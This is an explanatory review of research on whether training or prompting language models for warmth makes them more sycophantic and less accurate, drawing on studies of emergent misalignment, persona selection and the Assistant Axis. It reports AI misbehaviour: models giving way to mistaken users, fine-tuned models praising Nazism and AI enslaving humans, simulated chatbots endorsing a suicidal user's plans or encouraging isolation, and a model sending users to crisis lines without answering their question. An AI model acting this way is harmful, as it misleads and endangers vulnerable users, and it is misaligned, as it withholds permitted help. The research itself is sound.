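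The 164-word prompt gave the model only limited permission to be warm, though. It lists effort, impact and fair points to acknowledge, but doesn't mention fear or grief. It also includes an instruction to keep replies short and leaves out the friendly persona, either of which could make a model sound colder. A fairer test of the demand for accuracy would keep the friendly prompt and add only the instruction not to yield without new evidence.

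The researchers came closer to this with another long prompt, which keeps the rules about evidence and pressure but asks for proportionate warmth and specific recognition of what users disclose. Across the four models tested with this balanced prompt, acknowledgement failures on the 110 targeted scenarios were at most 1.8%, and sycophancy on the other 390 fell by roughly half or more compared with the friendly prompt. However, the researchers had tuned the prompt against the benchmark's scoring rules, so it might do less well elsewhere.

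The balanced prompt also worked less well when feelings were the main subject. The judge scored sycophancy in the 110 acknowledgement scenarios too, and the table compares these rates with those for the 390 scenarios that targeted sycophancy. The three figures are for the friendly, balanced and long accuracy prompts.

| Model | Sycophancy in the 390 sycophancy scenarios | Sycophancy in the 110 acknowledgement scenarios |
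|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% → 18.7% → 7.4% | 37.3% → 34.5% → 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% → 24.9% → 7.4% | 65.5% → 47.3% → 16.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% → 28.2% → 16.2% | 50.0% → 47.3% → 29.1% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% → 8.2% → 3.1% | 14.5% → 14.5% → 5.5% |

In the acknowledgement scenarios, the balanced prompt clearly helped only Gemini. DeepSeek's and GLM's rates changed by less than 3 points, and GPT-6-Astra's didn't change. With 110 scenarios, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. But the accuracy prompt produced much larger reductions in the same scenarios, so these models could have been less sycophantic. A developer who looked only at the headline results could overestimate how well the balanced prompt protects users who are both upset and mistaken.

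## Whether training for warmth makes models less accurate

If training a model to be warm also makes it less accurate, even people who only want a fact will get worse answers. In April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues reported in *Nature* that training for warmth has this effect. Shi and colleagues replied in October that most of the loss of accuracy comes from fine-tuning on unsuitable data, whatever its tone.

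### Retraining five models

Ibrahim and colleagues started with ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. They sorted the conversations into six types, such as factual questions, creative requests and refusals, and sampled equally from each, for a total of 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in the style of a close friend while keeping the facts the same, then compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals.

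They then fine-tuned five models from 2024: Llama-8B (8B means 8 billion weights), Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. Warmth scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the versions saved after two passes. People also rated these versions' replies as warmer than the original models' replies, so the evidence that fine-tuning made the models warmer doesn't depend only on the flawed automatic score.

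The researchers tested the models on 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded to be about a relative), and on all 125 questions from a set about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The researchers told it to mark an answer wrong only if the answer matched a known false one or contradicted the correct one, so being chatty did not count against a reply. Its marks agreed with one human rater's 90% of the time and with another's 86% of the time.

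The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks. The warm models' rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the researchers estimated an average increase of 7.43 points. When asked which war without US involvement had the most casualties, the warm GPT-4o named World War II, then added that the US "played a significant role in it".

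### When users are sad or mistaken

The researchers also added a sentence about the user's feelings, their relationship with the model or how much the answer mattered. When the sentence expressed sadness ("I'm feeling down about everything lately"), the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When it expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.2 points.

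In other versions, the user suggested a wrong answer, and the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Only about 3.4 points of that gap reflect a greater tendency to go along with the user (sycophancy), because in the same analysis the warm models' error rate was already 7.6 points higher when users suggested nothing. When messages contained both an emotion and a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 12.1 points higher than the originals'.

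### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The study's abstract gives a much larger figure, an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points. The 2025 version of the study by Ibrahim and colleagues helps explain the difference, because it reports results for each model and type of message. The table shows the increase in error rate in percentage points, averaged over the four question sets.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
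|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The full results cover 18 types of message for each of five models, or 90 combinations. The error rate rose by at least 10 points in about a third of these, nearly all from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. The largest rise was 27.5 points, though the rise on a single question set could have been larger. So "10 to 30 points" describes the worse cases, and 7.43 better describes the rise on an ordinary question.

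In the table, sadness widened the gap in the Llama and Qwen models but narrowed it in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five, and its warm version had the smallest increase in errors with sad users.

### Checking other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks.

Training for warmth barely changed the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge (MMLU) and mathematics (GSM8K), except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. GPT-4o also lost 2.1 points, a small drop but more than chance would readily explain. The extra errors therefore appeared mainly when the warm models answered in conversation.

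The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so the training had not simply removed their safeguards. Refusals of ordinary questions may slightly distort the accuracy figures, though, because the researchers excluded them from the results for every question set except disinformation. The original Llama models refused about 5% of the medical questions, and their warm versions refused fewer than 1%. If the originals would have got those questions wrong, excluding the refusals makes the originals look more accurate. But the other three models rarely refused, so this could account for only a point or two of the 8.6-point rise in errors on MedQA.

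Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. After adjusting for length, warmth training still increased errors by 6.99 points.

The most important check was to train models on cold replies. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the warmth from the warm rewrites, leaving direct, concise replies with the same information, and then trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of comparisons. Training on the same conversations did little harm when the replies were cold, so the tone of the replies must have mattered.

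However, training a model to be cold can also change its accuracy. On plain questions, the cold Llama-70B was 7.1 points more accurate than the original, perhaps because a direct style suits short factual questions. The gap between warm and cold models therefore combines any harm from warmth with any benefit from directness. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of replies may differ in more than warmth. They also trained the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one because the cold model's training was less stable, and the lower rate might have done less damage.

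Finally, they gave the original models the same warmth instructions as a system prompt, which had weaker and less consistent effects. In the 2025 results, the prompt raised Qwen-32B's error rate by 4.1 points on plain questions and by between 6 and 12 points when users stated a false belief. But it made Llama-70B 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions, and less accurate only when a false belief came with sadness, anger or high stakes. The eight-prompt experiment by Shi and colleagues found similarly mixed effects. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that models tended to be more sycophantic the more agreeable their persona was, but that having a persona usually made them less sycophantic than having none.

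### Warmth or agreeableness

Patterns in human writing may explain why a warmer tone produces more errors. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften the truth or tell white lies to protect a relationship. Warm language may therefore appear alongside agreement in human text, and a model trained to produce one may produce more of the other. This explanation fits the results of Sofroniew and colleagues, who got sycophantic replies by adding the "loving" vector.

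*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a way to make models warmer without making them less safe. Ordinary warmth training made models less safe in this study, unlike in Ibrahim and colleagues' test of refusals. Training that combined warmth with a less agreeable persona made four models safer, and their replies were warmer than the original models'.

The study explains this with two directions in a model's activations, one for warmth and one for complying with unsafe requests. If the angle between them is $\theta$, moving a distance $d$ towards warmth also moves the model $d\cos\theta$ towards compliance. With a cosine of 0.5, a step towards warmth moves the model half as far towards compliance. The new training gave a lower cosine than ordinary warmth training in three of the four models. But ordinary warmth training also lowered the cosine from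 its starting value and still made models less safe, so the angle can't be the full explanation.

MMLU scores still fell modestly in all four models after the new training. Making a warm model less agreeable may therefore fix one problem but leave others caused by fine-tuning.

### Training on conversations nobody had rewritten

Shi and colleagues argue that the *Nature* study lacks a basic comparison, a model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. With $E$ for the error rate, the total effect of warmth training has two parts:

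$$E_{\mathrm{warm}}-E_{\mathrm{original}}=(E_{\mathrm{neutral}}-E_{\mathrm{original}})+(E_{\mathrm{warm}}-E_{\mathrm{neutral}})$$

Some of the increase in errors comes from fine-tuning on these conversations at all, and the rest comes from warmth. If a warm model's error rate is 7 points higher than the original's, and a neutral model's is 6 points higher, warmth accounts for only 1 point.

To measure both parts, the researchers prepared 15,870 ShareGPT conversations in three versions. The neutral version kept ChatGPT's original replies, and the warm version used rewrites based on Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions. The adaptive version varied the tone by topic: direct for facts and code, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for medical and legal matters, and warm for emotional support. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size on each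 version.

The table gives scores out of 100 for the original model, then after neutral and warm training.

| Test | Llama | Qwen3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall (TriviaQA) | 66 → 64 / 60 | 54 → 49 / 45 | 49 → 35 / 44 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 74 → 65 / 65 | 82 → 73 / 76 | 73 → 70 / 71 |
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 59 → 57 / 56 | 66 → 63 / 62 | 68 → 58 / 59 |
| Medical reasoning (Medical-o1) | 43 → 42 / 41 | 49 → 37 / 35 | 47 → 37 / 37 |
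| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 39 → 25 / 41 | 83 → 84 / 80 | 82 → 55 / 59 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 50 → 34 / 42 | 31 → 63 / 65 | 68 → 42 / 57 |

The first three tests use questions from sets that Ibrahim and colleagues also used. Across these tests and all three models, scores fell by an average of 6.3 points after neutral training and 5.9 points after warm training. Because neutral training lowered scores about as much, the 5.9-point drop can't all be attributed to warmth.

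The effect differed between models. On factual recall, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 scored 4 points lower than the neutral versions, which suggests that warmth itself reduced accuracy somewhat. The warm version of DeepSeek scored 9 points higher than the neutral one. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so it normally works through a problem before answering, but the ShareGPT replies contain no such reasoning. Training on them may have weakened the model's reasoning, which would also help to explain its 27-point fall in mathematics after neutral training.

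Shi and colleagues write in their abstract that "Warmth is not the root cause, the distribution shift is", but in their discussion they attribute the damage to both the unsuitable data and the choice of tone. Their results support this more moderate conclusion better.

### How a mismatch could cause errors

Shi and colleagues propose distribution shift as the explanation. ShareGPT contains long conversations on many subjects, while most of their tests consist of a single question with a short answer. Training on long conversations can make a model worse at these tests, even if every training reply is true.

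Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts without changing its tone. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 11 to 12 points lower on recall of facts they already knew after ordinary fine-tuning on new facts than after fine-tuning on familiar ones. With self-distillation, which keeps a model close to its own earlier predictions, the difference was 2 to 3 points.

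The KL divergence, which RLHF uses to keep a model near its starting point, can also measure how far fine-tuning has moved it:

$$D=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

$\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_\theta$ is the fine-tuned one. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that this distance, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between the distance and the drop in performance on other tasks. Distance probably matters, but it leaves much of the forgetting unexplained.

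This makes warmth and distribution shift harder to treat as rival explanations, because a new tone is itself a shift. Suppose a model answers the question about coughing with a cold reply 90% of the time and a warm one 10% of the time. If warmth training changes these shares to 20% cold and 80% warm, $D$ is about 1.15. If neutral training changes them only to 80% cold and 20% warm, $D$ is about 0.04. Warmth training could therefore cause forgetting by moving the model further from its usual replies, even if kindness and dishonesty are not linked. Cold training might then do less harm than warmth training because it moves the model less, which researchers could check by measuring $D$ after each kind of training.

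### Data that match the tasks

If the mismatch causes the damage, more suitable data should reduce it. Shi and colleagues compiled 4,803 examples from ten sources that matched the abilities they planned to test, including mathematics problems, medical questions and requests for emotional support. GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies to them, one warm throughout and the other in a tone suited to each source.

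Training on the warm set lowered scores by an average of 0.6 points across the same three tests and three models, compared with 5.9 points for the warm ShareGPT conversations. Part of the improvement on MedQA may come from training on other MedQA questions. But the training data did not draw on TriviaQA or TruthfulQA, and scores on those tests did not fall much either.

This is encouraging, but the comparison changed several things at once. The matched set was less than a third as large, so the models had less opportunity to forget. They also ended up less warm than with the ShareGPT data. On the five-point counselling test, the warm ShareGPT data had raised Llama's empathy score by 0.81 and DeepSeek's by 0.94, while the matched data raised both only slightly and lowered Qwen3's. The comparison therefore can't show that a large increase in warmth is harmless.

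Honesty under pressure also fell after warm training on the matched data, by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen3 and 13 in DeepSeek. With the adaptive tone, it fell by 8 points in Llama and 6 in DeepSeek but rose by 20 in Qwen3. The user prompts were the same in both sets and GPT-4o wrote all the replies, so this comparison is the strongest evidence in Shi and colleagues' results that uniform warmth can do harm. However, the adaptive replies included firm corrections of users' mistakes, so they may have differed from the warm replies in content as well as tone.

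### Emotional messages and EMOFACT

Shi and colleagues also built a benchmark called EMOFACT to test whether emotional messages make models less accurate. They took 1,664 questions from ten of their tests and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each one, which produced 13,312 emotional versions. One is a mathematics problem about typing speed that ends with the user feeling "lost in a dark void".

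They tested the original Llama and DeepSeek models and the versions trained on matched data. The table gives scores out of 100, without and with the emotional sentence.

| Model | Honesty under pressure | Medical reasoning | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 36 → 47 | 43 → 29 | 69 → 65 |
| Llama, warm | 29 → 38 | 53 → 49 | 66 → 61 |
| Llama, adaptive | 40 → 64 | 50 → 46 | 65 → 62 |
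| DeepSeek, original | 62 → 71 | 51 → 45 | 49 → 45 |
| DeepSeek, warm | 52 → 61 | 51 → 46 | 48 → 47 |
| DeepSeek, adaptive | 65 → 70 | 44 → 47 | 43 → 42 |

Honesty rose in all six versions. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotional messages prompt a more careful response. The scores may instead have risen because of how the test defines dishonesty. A user might ask for an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax, and the model counts as dishonest if it writes an article that contradicts what it says elsewhere. If the user also sounds desperate and the model offers support instead of writing the article, it avoids the contradiction without being any more truthful.

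Something similar did happen with medical questions, where the original Llama sometimes directed emotional users to crisis services without answering their questions. This is a clear case of goal displacement. It scored 42 when the emotional sentence came before the question but only 17 when it came after. The position mattered much less for the other versions of Llama. There were only 100 original medical questions, though, so small changes in this column are uncertain.

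In Ibrahim and colleagues' *Nature* study, the accuracy gap between warm and original models widened on average when users expressed sadness. EMOFACT shows no such pattern. Emotional wording lowered the original Llama's medical reasoning score by 14 points and the warm version's by 4. For DeepSeek, the drops were 6 and 5 points, respectively. But EMOFACT didn't include the models trained on warm ShareGPT conversations, which are the closest equivalents to those in the *Nature* study, so its results do not overturn the earlier finding.

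### Why the two controls disagree

Cold training had little effect on accuracy in one study, but neutral training reduced it a lot in the other. If fine-tuning on ShareGPT conversations makes a model less accurate whatever the tone, the cold models should have become less accurate too. The cold and neutral controls differed in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

| | Cold control | Neutral control |
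|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
| Who wrote the replies | ChatGPT, then GPT-4o as rewriter | ChatGPT |
| Models | Qwen-32B, Llama-70B, GPT-4o | Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, all 8B |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 (undisclosed for GPT-4o) | 0.00002 |
| Most test answers | Free text | Multiple choice, exact match or a set format |

Shi and colleagues trained their models more intensively than Ibrahim and colleagues trained their warm models. They went through 15,870 conversations once, compared with 1,617 conversations twice, which is about five times as many in total, and used a learning rate twice as high.

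Model size may matter just as much. The models in the neutral control had at most 8 billion weights, while the smallest open model in the cold control had 32 billion. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model needs enough capacity to learn new material without forgetting the old, although most of its experiments used models with at most 46 million weights. In the *Nature* study, Llama-8B was the only model with a large drop on MMLU, and the researchers did not train a cold version of it. A cold version might have lost accuracy, as Shi and colleagues' neutral version did.

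The replies in the two controls also came from different models. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) found that models that process images and text forgot more when they trained on reasoning by GPT-4o than on reasoning they had generated themselves. They assigned GPT-4o's text a lower probability, so learning it required larger changes. Most of the models trained on the controls would have been unlikely to write either set of replies, but GPT-4o's concise rewrites may have been closer to what a model from 2024 would write than ChatGPT's older replies were.

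Differences in test format also complicate the evidence. Before any retraining, Llama-3.1-8B scored 77% on GSM8K in Ibrahim and colleagues' test, where the prompt let it reason step by step, and 39% in Shi and colleagues' test, where the prompt required a bare number in a fixed format. Fine-tuning on conversations could make a model worse at following such a format without making it worse at mathematics. Shi and colleagues' TriviaQA test has the same weakness, because answers had to match almost exactly.

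Shi and colleagues' tests may also have missed some of the harm from warmth. The original Llama's scores match those from their minimal prompt on ten of the eleven benchmarks, so the researchers apparently used that prompt, which bans emotional language, when testing the retrained models. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for errors in ordinary conversation, where no such instruction limits a warm model's emotional language.

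Their disagreement about sycophancy is even harder to judge. In Shi and colleagues' test, the original models avoided the user's opinion only 3.7%, 6.4% and 4.3% of the time. These scores had little room to fall, so the test could not have detected much of an increase in sycophancy. The neutral control therefore leaves the *Nature* study's findings about false beliefs largely untested.

### An experiment that could decide

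Ibrahim and colleagues showed that their method of making models warmer also made them less accurate in conversation, and that in three large models the tone of the training replies affected how much accuracy fell. They did not establish how much less accurate a warm model is than a neutral one. Shi and colleagues showed that, in small models, neutral training can lower scores as much as warm training does, so an increase in errors after warmth training doesn't by itself show that warmth caused it. But Shi and colleagues didn't include the larger models or repeat the test in which warm models did worst, when sad users stated false beliefs.

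A better experiment would train Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on the same conversations, with one model rewriting every reply in neutral, warm and cold versions so that all three are written by the same model. Each version would get the same amount of training and the same learning rate, with several runs of each. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with an equal number of examples matched to the tasks, including the neutral version that Shi and colleagues left out. Human raters would confirm that the warm models are equally warm whichever data they were trained on.

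The tests should include both free-answer and multiple-choice questions, some asked plainly, some by users who express sadness and some by users who state a false belief. Testing a current model would also help. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 2026 models and found that about a third of the sycophancy failures with the friendly prompt were severe. But the prompts differed in more than tone, so we can't tell from the results how much of the problem came from warmth.

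If distribution shift is the main cause, the neutral and warm models should lose similar amounts of accuracy on ShareGPT data, and both should lose much less on matched data. If warmth is the main cause, the warm models should make more errors than the neutral ones with either kind of data, and the gap should be widest when a sad user is wrong. A fourth set of replies, warm but firm about mistakes, could test whether the harm comes from the friendly tone or from the reluctance to disagree. If the friendly tone alone is harmless, a model trained on these replies should comfort the grieving user and still correct their belief about coughing as reliably as the neutral model.

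## How changes at one stage alter the others

Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer also made them less accurate. This suggests that the stages of training are connected, whereas the layered account treats them as separate controls, with one stage for ability, another for style and prompts for fine adjustment. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of how they are connected.

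### Post-training as the choice of a character

A model predicts human writing better if it keeps track of what the people in it feel and want. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that pre-training therefore teaches a model to simulate a large cast of personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

This agrees with the layered account on where the capacity for empathy comes from, and other studies support that part of the account. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers detect emotion in the activations of base models as well as they do in instruction-tuned ones. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for personas from versions of a model saved early in pre-training and found that they could still steer the finished model.

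The two accounts disagree about what a model learns from fine-tuning on a warm example reply. In the layered account, it learns a style. In the persona selection model, the reply is evidence about the Assistant's character, which includes beliefs and habits as well as tone, so training on it should make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would write it.

In its strictest form, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong for the evidence, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating. We can write this as

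$$P(c\mid x,y)=\frac{P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c)}{\sum_{c'}P(c')\,P(y\mid x,c')}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the starting probability that the Assistant is character $c$, and $P(y\mid x,c)$ is the probability that this character answers message $x$ with reply $y$.

Suppose the Assistant could be a brusque expert, an honest friend or a flatterer. One training example is a sympathetic reply to someone who has had a bad day, with no facts in dispute. The expert would write this reply 10% of the time, and the other two would each write it 60% of the time. Another example sympathises with a user but also corrects their mistake. The expert would write this one 10% of the time, the honest friend 50% and the flatterer 5%. The table uses these invented numbers to show the effect of each example on its own.

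| Character | Before training | After the sympathetic reply | After the sympathetic correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brusque expert | 50% | 14% | 24% |
| Honest friend | 30% | 51% | 71% |
| Flatterer | 20% | 34% | 5% |

The flatterer becomes more likely after the first example even though it contains no flattery, because flatterers write sympathetic messages too. A thousand more examples like it would eliminate the expert but leave the ratio of honest friend to flatterer at 3 to 2. So the persona selection model predicts that warmth training will make a model more sycophantic unless the examples include situations where an honest friend and a flatterer would behave differently.

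Small untruths in training data could matter for the same reason. Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to deny having a system prompt when it does have one will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. If so, the highly rated reply containing "I've been there too" in the empathy training data described earlier might teach a model that the Assistant is either human or dishonest.

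### What insecure code did to a model's other behaviour

Some evidence for the persona selection model comes from training unrelated to warmth. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans.

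Another model judged how harmful the answers were. On eight selected questions, the trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after training was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

Their control experiments help explain the effect. It did not appear when a model was trained on secure code or trained to comply with harmful requests. Nor did it appear when the researchers kept the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask for it, for a lesson, for example. The code was identical, so the difference must lie in what it implied about the writer. Someone who puts flaws in a stranger's program is probably malicious, unless the stranger asked for them, in which case the writer is just being helpful.

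This finding fits the persona selection model very well, but the model did not predict it. Betley and colleagues first released the finding in February 2025, a year before Marks and colleagues published the model.

The effect doesn't depend on post-training. Betley and colleagues trained a base model on the same insecure code, and it answered every question by writing more code. When they placed the questions inside the code of a web application, the base model gave misaligned answers more often than its post-trained counterpart. The exact rates are uncertain because some answers, such as code for a pop-up message reading "join my cult", could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

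The judge scored harm, not empathy, and a harmful reply can show an excellent understanding of the user's feelings, as a skilled manipulator's does. Secretly sabotaging someone's code is also much stronger evidence of bad character than a sympathetic phrase is of flattery, so the rates of 20% and 50% are weak evidence about the side effects of warmth training.

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on personas with narcissistic and other antisocial traits, then gave them a questionnaire about empathy. Their scores for affective empathy fell, but narcissistic models averaged 4.16 for cognitive empathy, compared with 3.62 for the baseline. The people in the study showed a similar trend. Fine-tuning can therefore move questionnaire scores for two kinds of empathy in opposite directions, though a model that describes itself as cold might still write a kind reply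 to a grieving user.

Earlier stages seem to influence where the effects of narrow training appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's activations on a question before narrow training could be used to predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards, even when the activations came from the pre-trained model. How much a trained persona spreads beyond the subject of its training data also follows a pattern. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often the persona appeared inside and outside that subject. Across five models, the two rates fell on approximately the same straight line after a standard statistical transformation (the probit).

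### Whether caring brings flattery with it

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested the idea of linked traits much more broadly. They took 24 traits, including sycophancy and caring about the user, and tried to increase each one in three models. They used system prompts, examples in the prompt, SFT on 50 example replies, and reinforcement learning. Each time, they measured all the other traits too. For a target trait A and another trait B, the spillover is

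$$S(A\to B)=\text{score for }B\text{ after raising }A-\text{score for }B\text{ before}$$

with scores on a standardised scale. The average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the target.

Traits that go together in people went together only weakly in models, although they should also go together in models if the Assistant is a humanlike character. Predictions based on human psychology had a correlation of 0.32 with the changes that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused in untrained traits, while the results of the same training on other models had a correlation of 0.71. Some of the human-based predictions were in the wrong direction. For example, training models to be cooperative made them less agreeable, less caring towards users and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

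Hunter and colleagues also found groups of traits that rose and fell together. One group included caring about the user and agreeableness, while another included sycophancy, narcissism, power-seeking and a liking for risk. The same groups appeared in all three models. This suggests that developers can make a model more caring without making it more sycophantic.

This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the studies in which warmer models were more sycophantic. Caring about a user is different from sounding friendly. Hunter and colleagues also screened their training examples to reduce the overlap between traits, so their caring replies probably contained less flattery than ordinary warm replies do, which would make them more like the sympathetic correction in the invented example than the simple message of sympathy.

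Another result from the study is more worrying for developers. Training one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, to raise other traits lowered caring about the user by an average of 0.99 on the standardised scale, and even training on examples that expressed no trait in particular lowered it by 0.34. Across all 24 traits, the average changes closely resembled a return to the base model, with a correlation of 0.88. Later fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose may therefore undo some of the care that the original post-training added. The study used one training run for each combination and relied on a model as judge, so the individual figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

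Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive". Their main objection is that SFT and reinforcement learning aimed at the same trait produced rather different side effects, with a correlation of 0.42. If only the target character mattered, the two training methods should have had much the same effects.

### What a character can't explain

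Marks and colleagues are unsure how much their account explains. At one extreme, the language model only runs the Assistant, as an operating system runs a program, and anything resembling a goal belongs to the Assistant character. At the other, the language model has alien goals of its own, which the character hides.

They also describe a possibility in between, which they call a router. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch to whichever persona holds a particular user's attention, even though none of the personas has that aim. With a lonely user, this could produce an affectionate companion that no developer asked for.

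The evidence doesn't settle how much post-training adds to what a model learned in pre-training. Post-trained models mostly reuse representations from pre-training, but a small fraction are new (under 1% in one study that Marks and colleagues cite). The new ones often relate to behaviour specific to assistants, such as refusing requests, responding to false information and answering questions about the model's emotions. Two of these behaviours matter for empathy and sycophancy, so even a small fraction of new representations could be important. Marks and colleagues also expect that much more post-training would create more opportunities for behaviour that doesn't come from any persona.

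*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* is harder to explain with the persona selection model. In this study, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. The persona selection model's explanation depends on what sort of character would write a given text, which is not obvious for a list of harmless numbers. Empathy data written by a model might likewise pass on traits of that model that no reader could spot in the replies.

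### The Assistant Axis

If post-training selects a character, there should be some way to measure how closely a model is keeping to it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for one in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role they used five system prompts and 240 questions, which produced 1,200 replies. A judge model removed replies that didn't play the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They also collected 1,200 replies from the model behaving normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

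$$a=\bar h_{\mathrm{Assistant}}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\bar h_r$$

The first term is the average activation for normal replies, and $\bar h_r$ is the average for role $r$. A reply further along $a$ is more like the default Assistant's.

The axis closely matches the main dimension along which the roles differ. In all three models, this dimension runs from characters such as bards and ghosts to professional roles such as reviewers and consultants, and the default Assistant is almost at the professional end.

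Being like the Assistant is different from being empathetic. In Qwen, a separate dimension seems to run from caregivers, counsellors and healers to hackers, spies and robots. The default Assistant wasn't near either end, which makes sense for a general-purpose chatbot that has to debug software as well as comfort people.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether the axis already had a meaning before post-training. They took it from the finished versions of two models and used it to steer the base versions, which were completing sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the completions mention therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. It also made the base models use more words such as "friendly" and "kind" when describing themselves. The researchers conclude that the Assistant inherits its traits mainly from helpful human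 characters and later acquires other associations, such as being an AI. However, both base models date from 2024, so they may also have learned from text by earlier chatbots.

### How emotional conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues tested whether models stay near the Assistant end by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Every pairing of model and simulated user produced 100 conversations in each of four areas. The three models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with coding or writing. They moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

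Vulnerable disclosures were one kind of message that caused this. Anthropic gives the example of a user whose hands shook too badly to centre the clay in a pottery class.

How close a reply is to the trained default depends largely on the user's latest message, not simply on how long the conversation has run. The content of that message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply moved from the previous one. In one conversation that began with a role-play about insider trading, ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought Qwen back to the Assistant end. But a distressed user may send a series of vulnerable messages, each of which can keep the model away from its default.

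Moving away from the Assistant isn't always harmful. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, and a comforting voice would sound less like a consultant's. But replies near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful, and harmful replies became more common further away, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

In one simulated conversation, a distressed user became attached to Llama. The model was cautious at first and said its purpose was to provide assistance. Later it claimed never to have interacted with anyone like the user, and when the user talked of leaving the world behind, it endorsed the idea. In another, Qwen promised a user who was cutting off contact with other people, "I will be with you forever". As the replies became warmer, they showed less understanding of what the user needed, so they are poor examples of empathetic behaviour.

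Lu and colleagues reduced such failures by activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here $h$ is the model's activation at one layer, $v$ is the direction of the Assistant Axis and $\tau$ is the minimum position allowed along that axis. If $\tau$ is 5, the formula raises a position of 3 to 5 and leaves a position of 6 unchanged.

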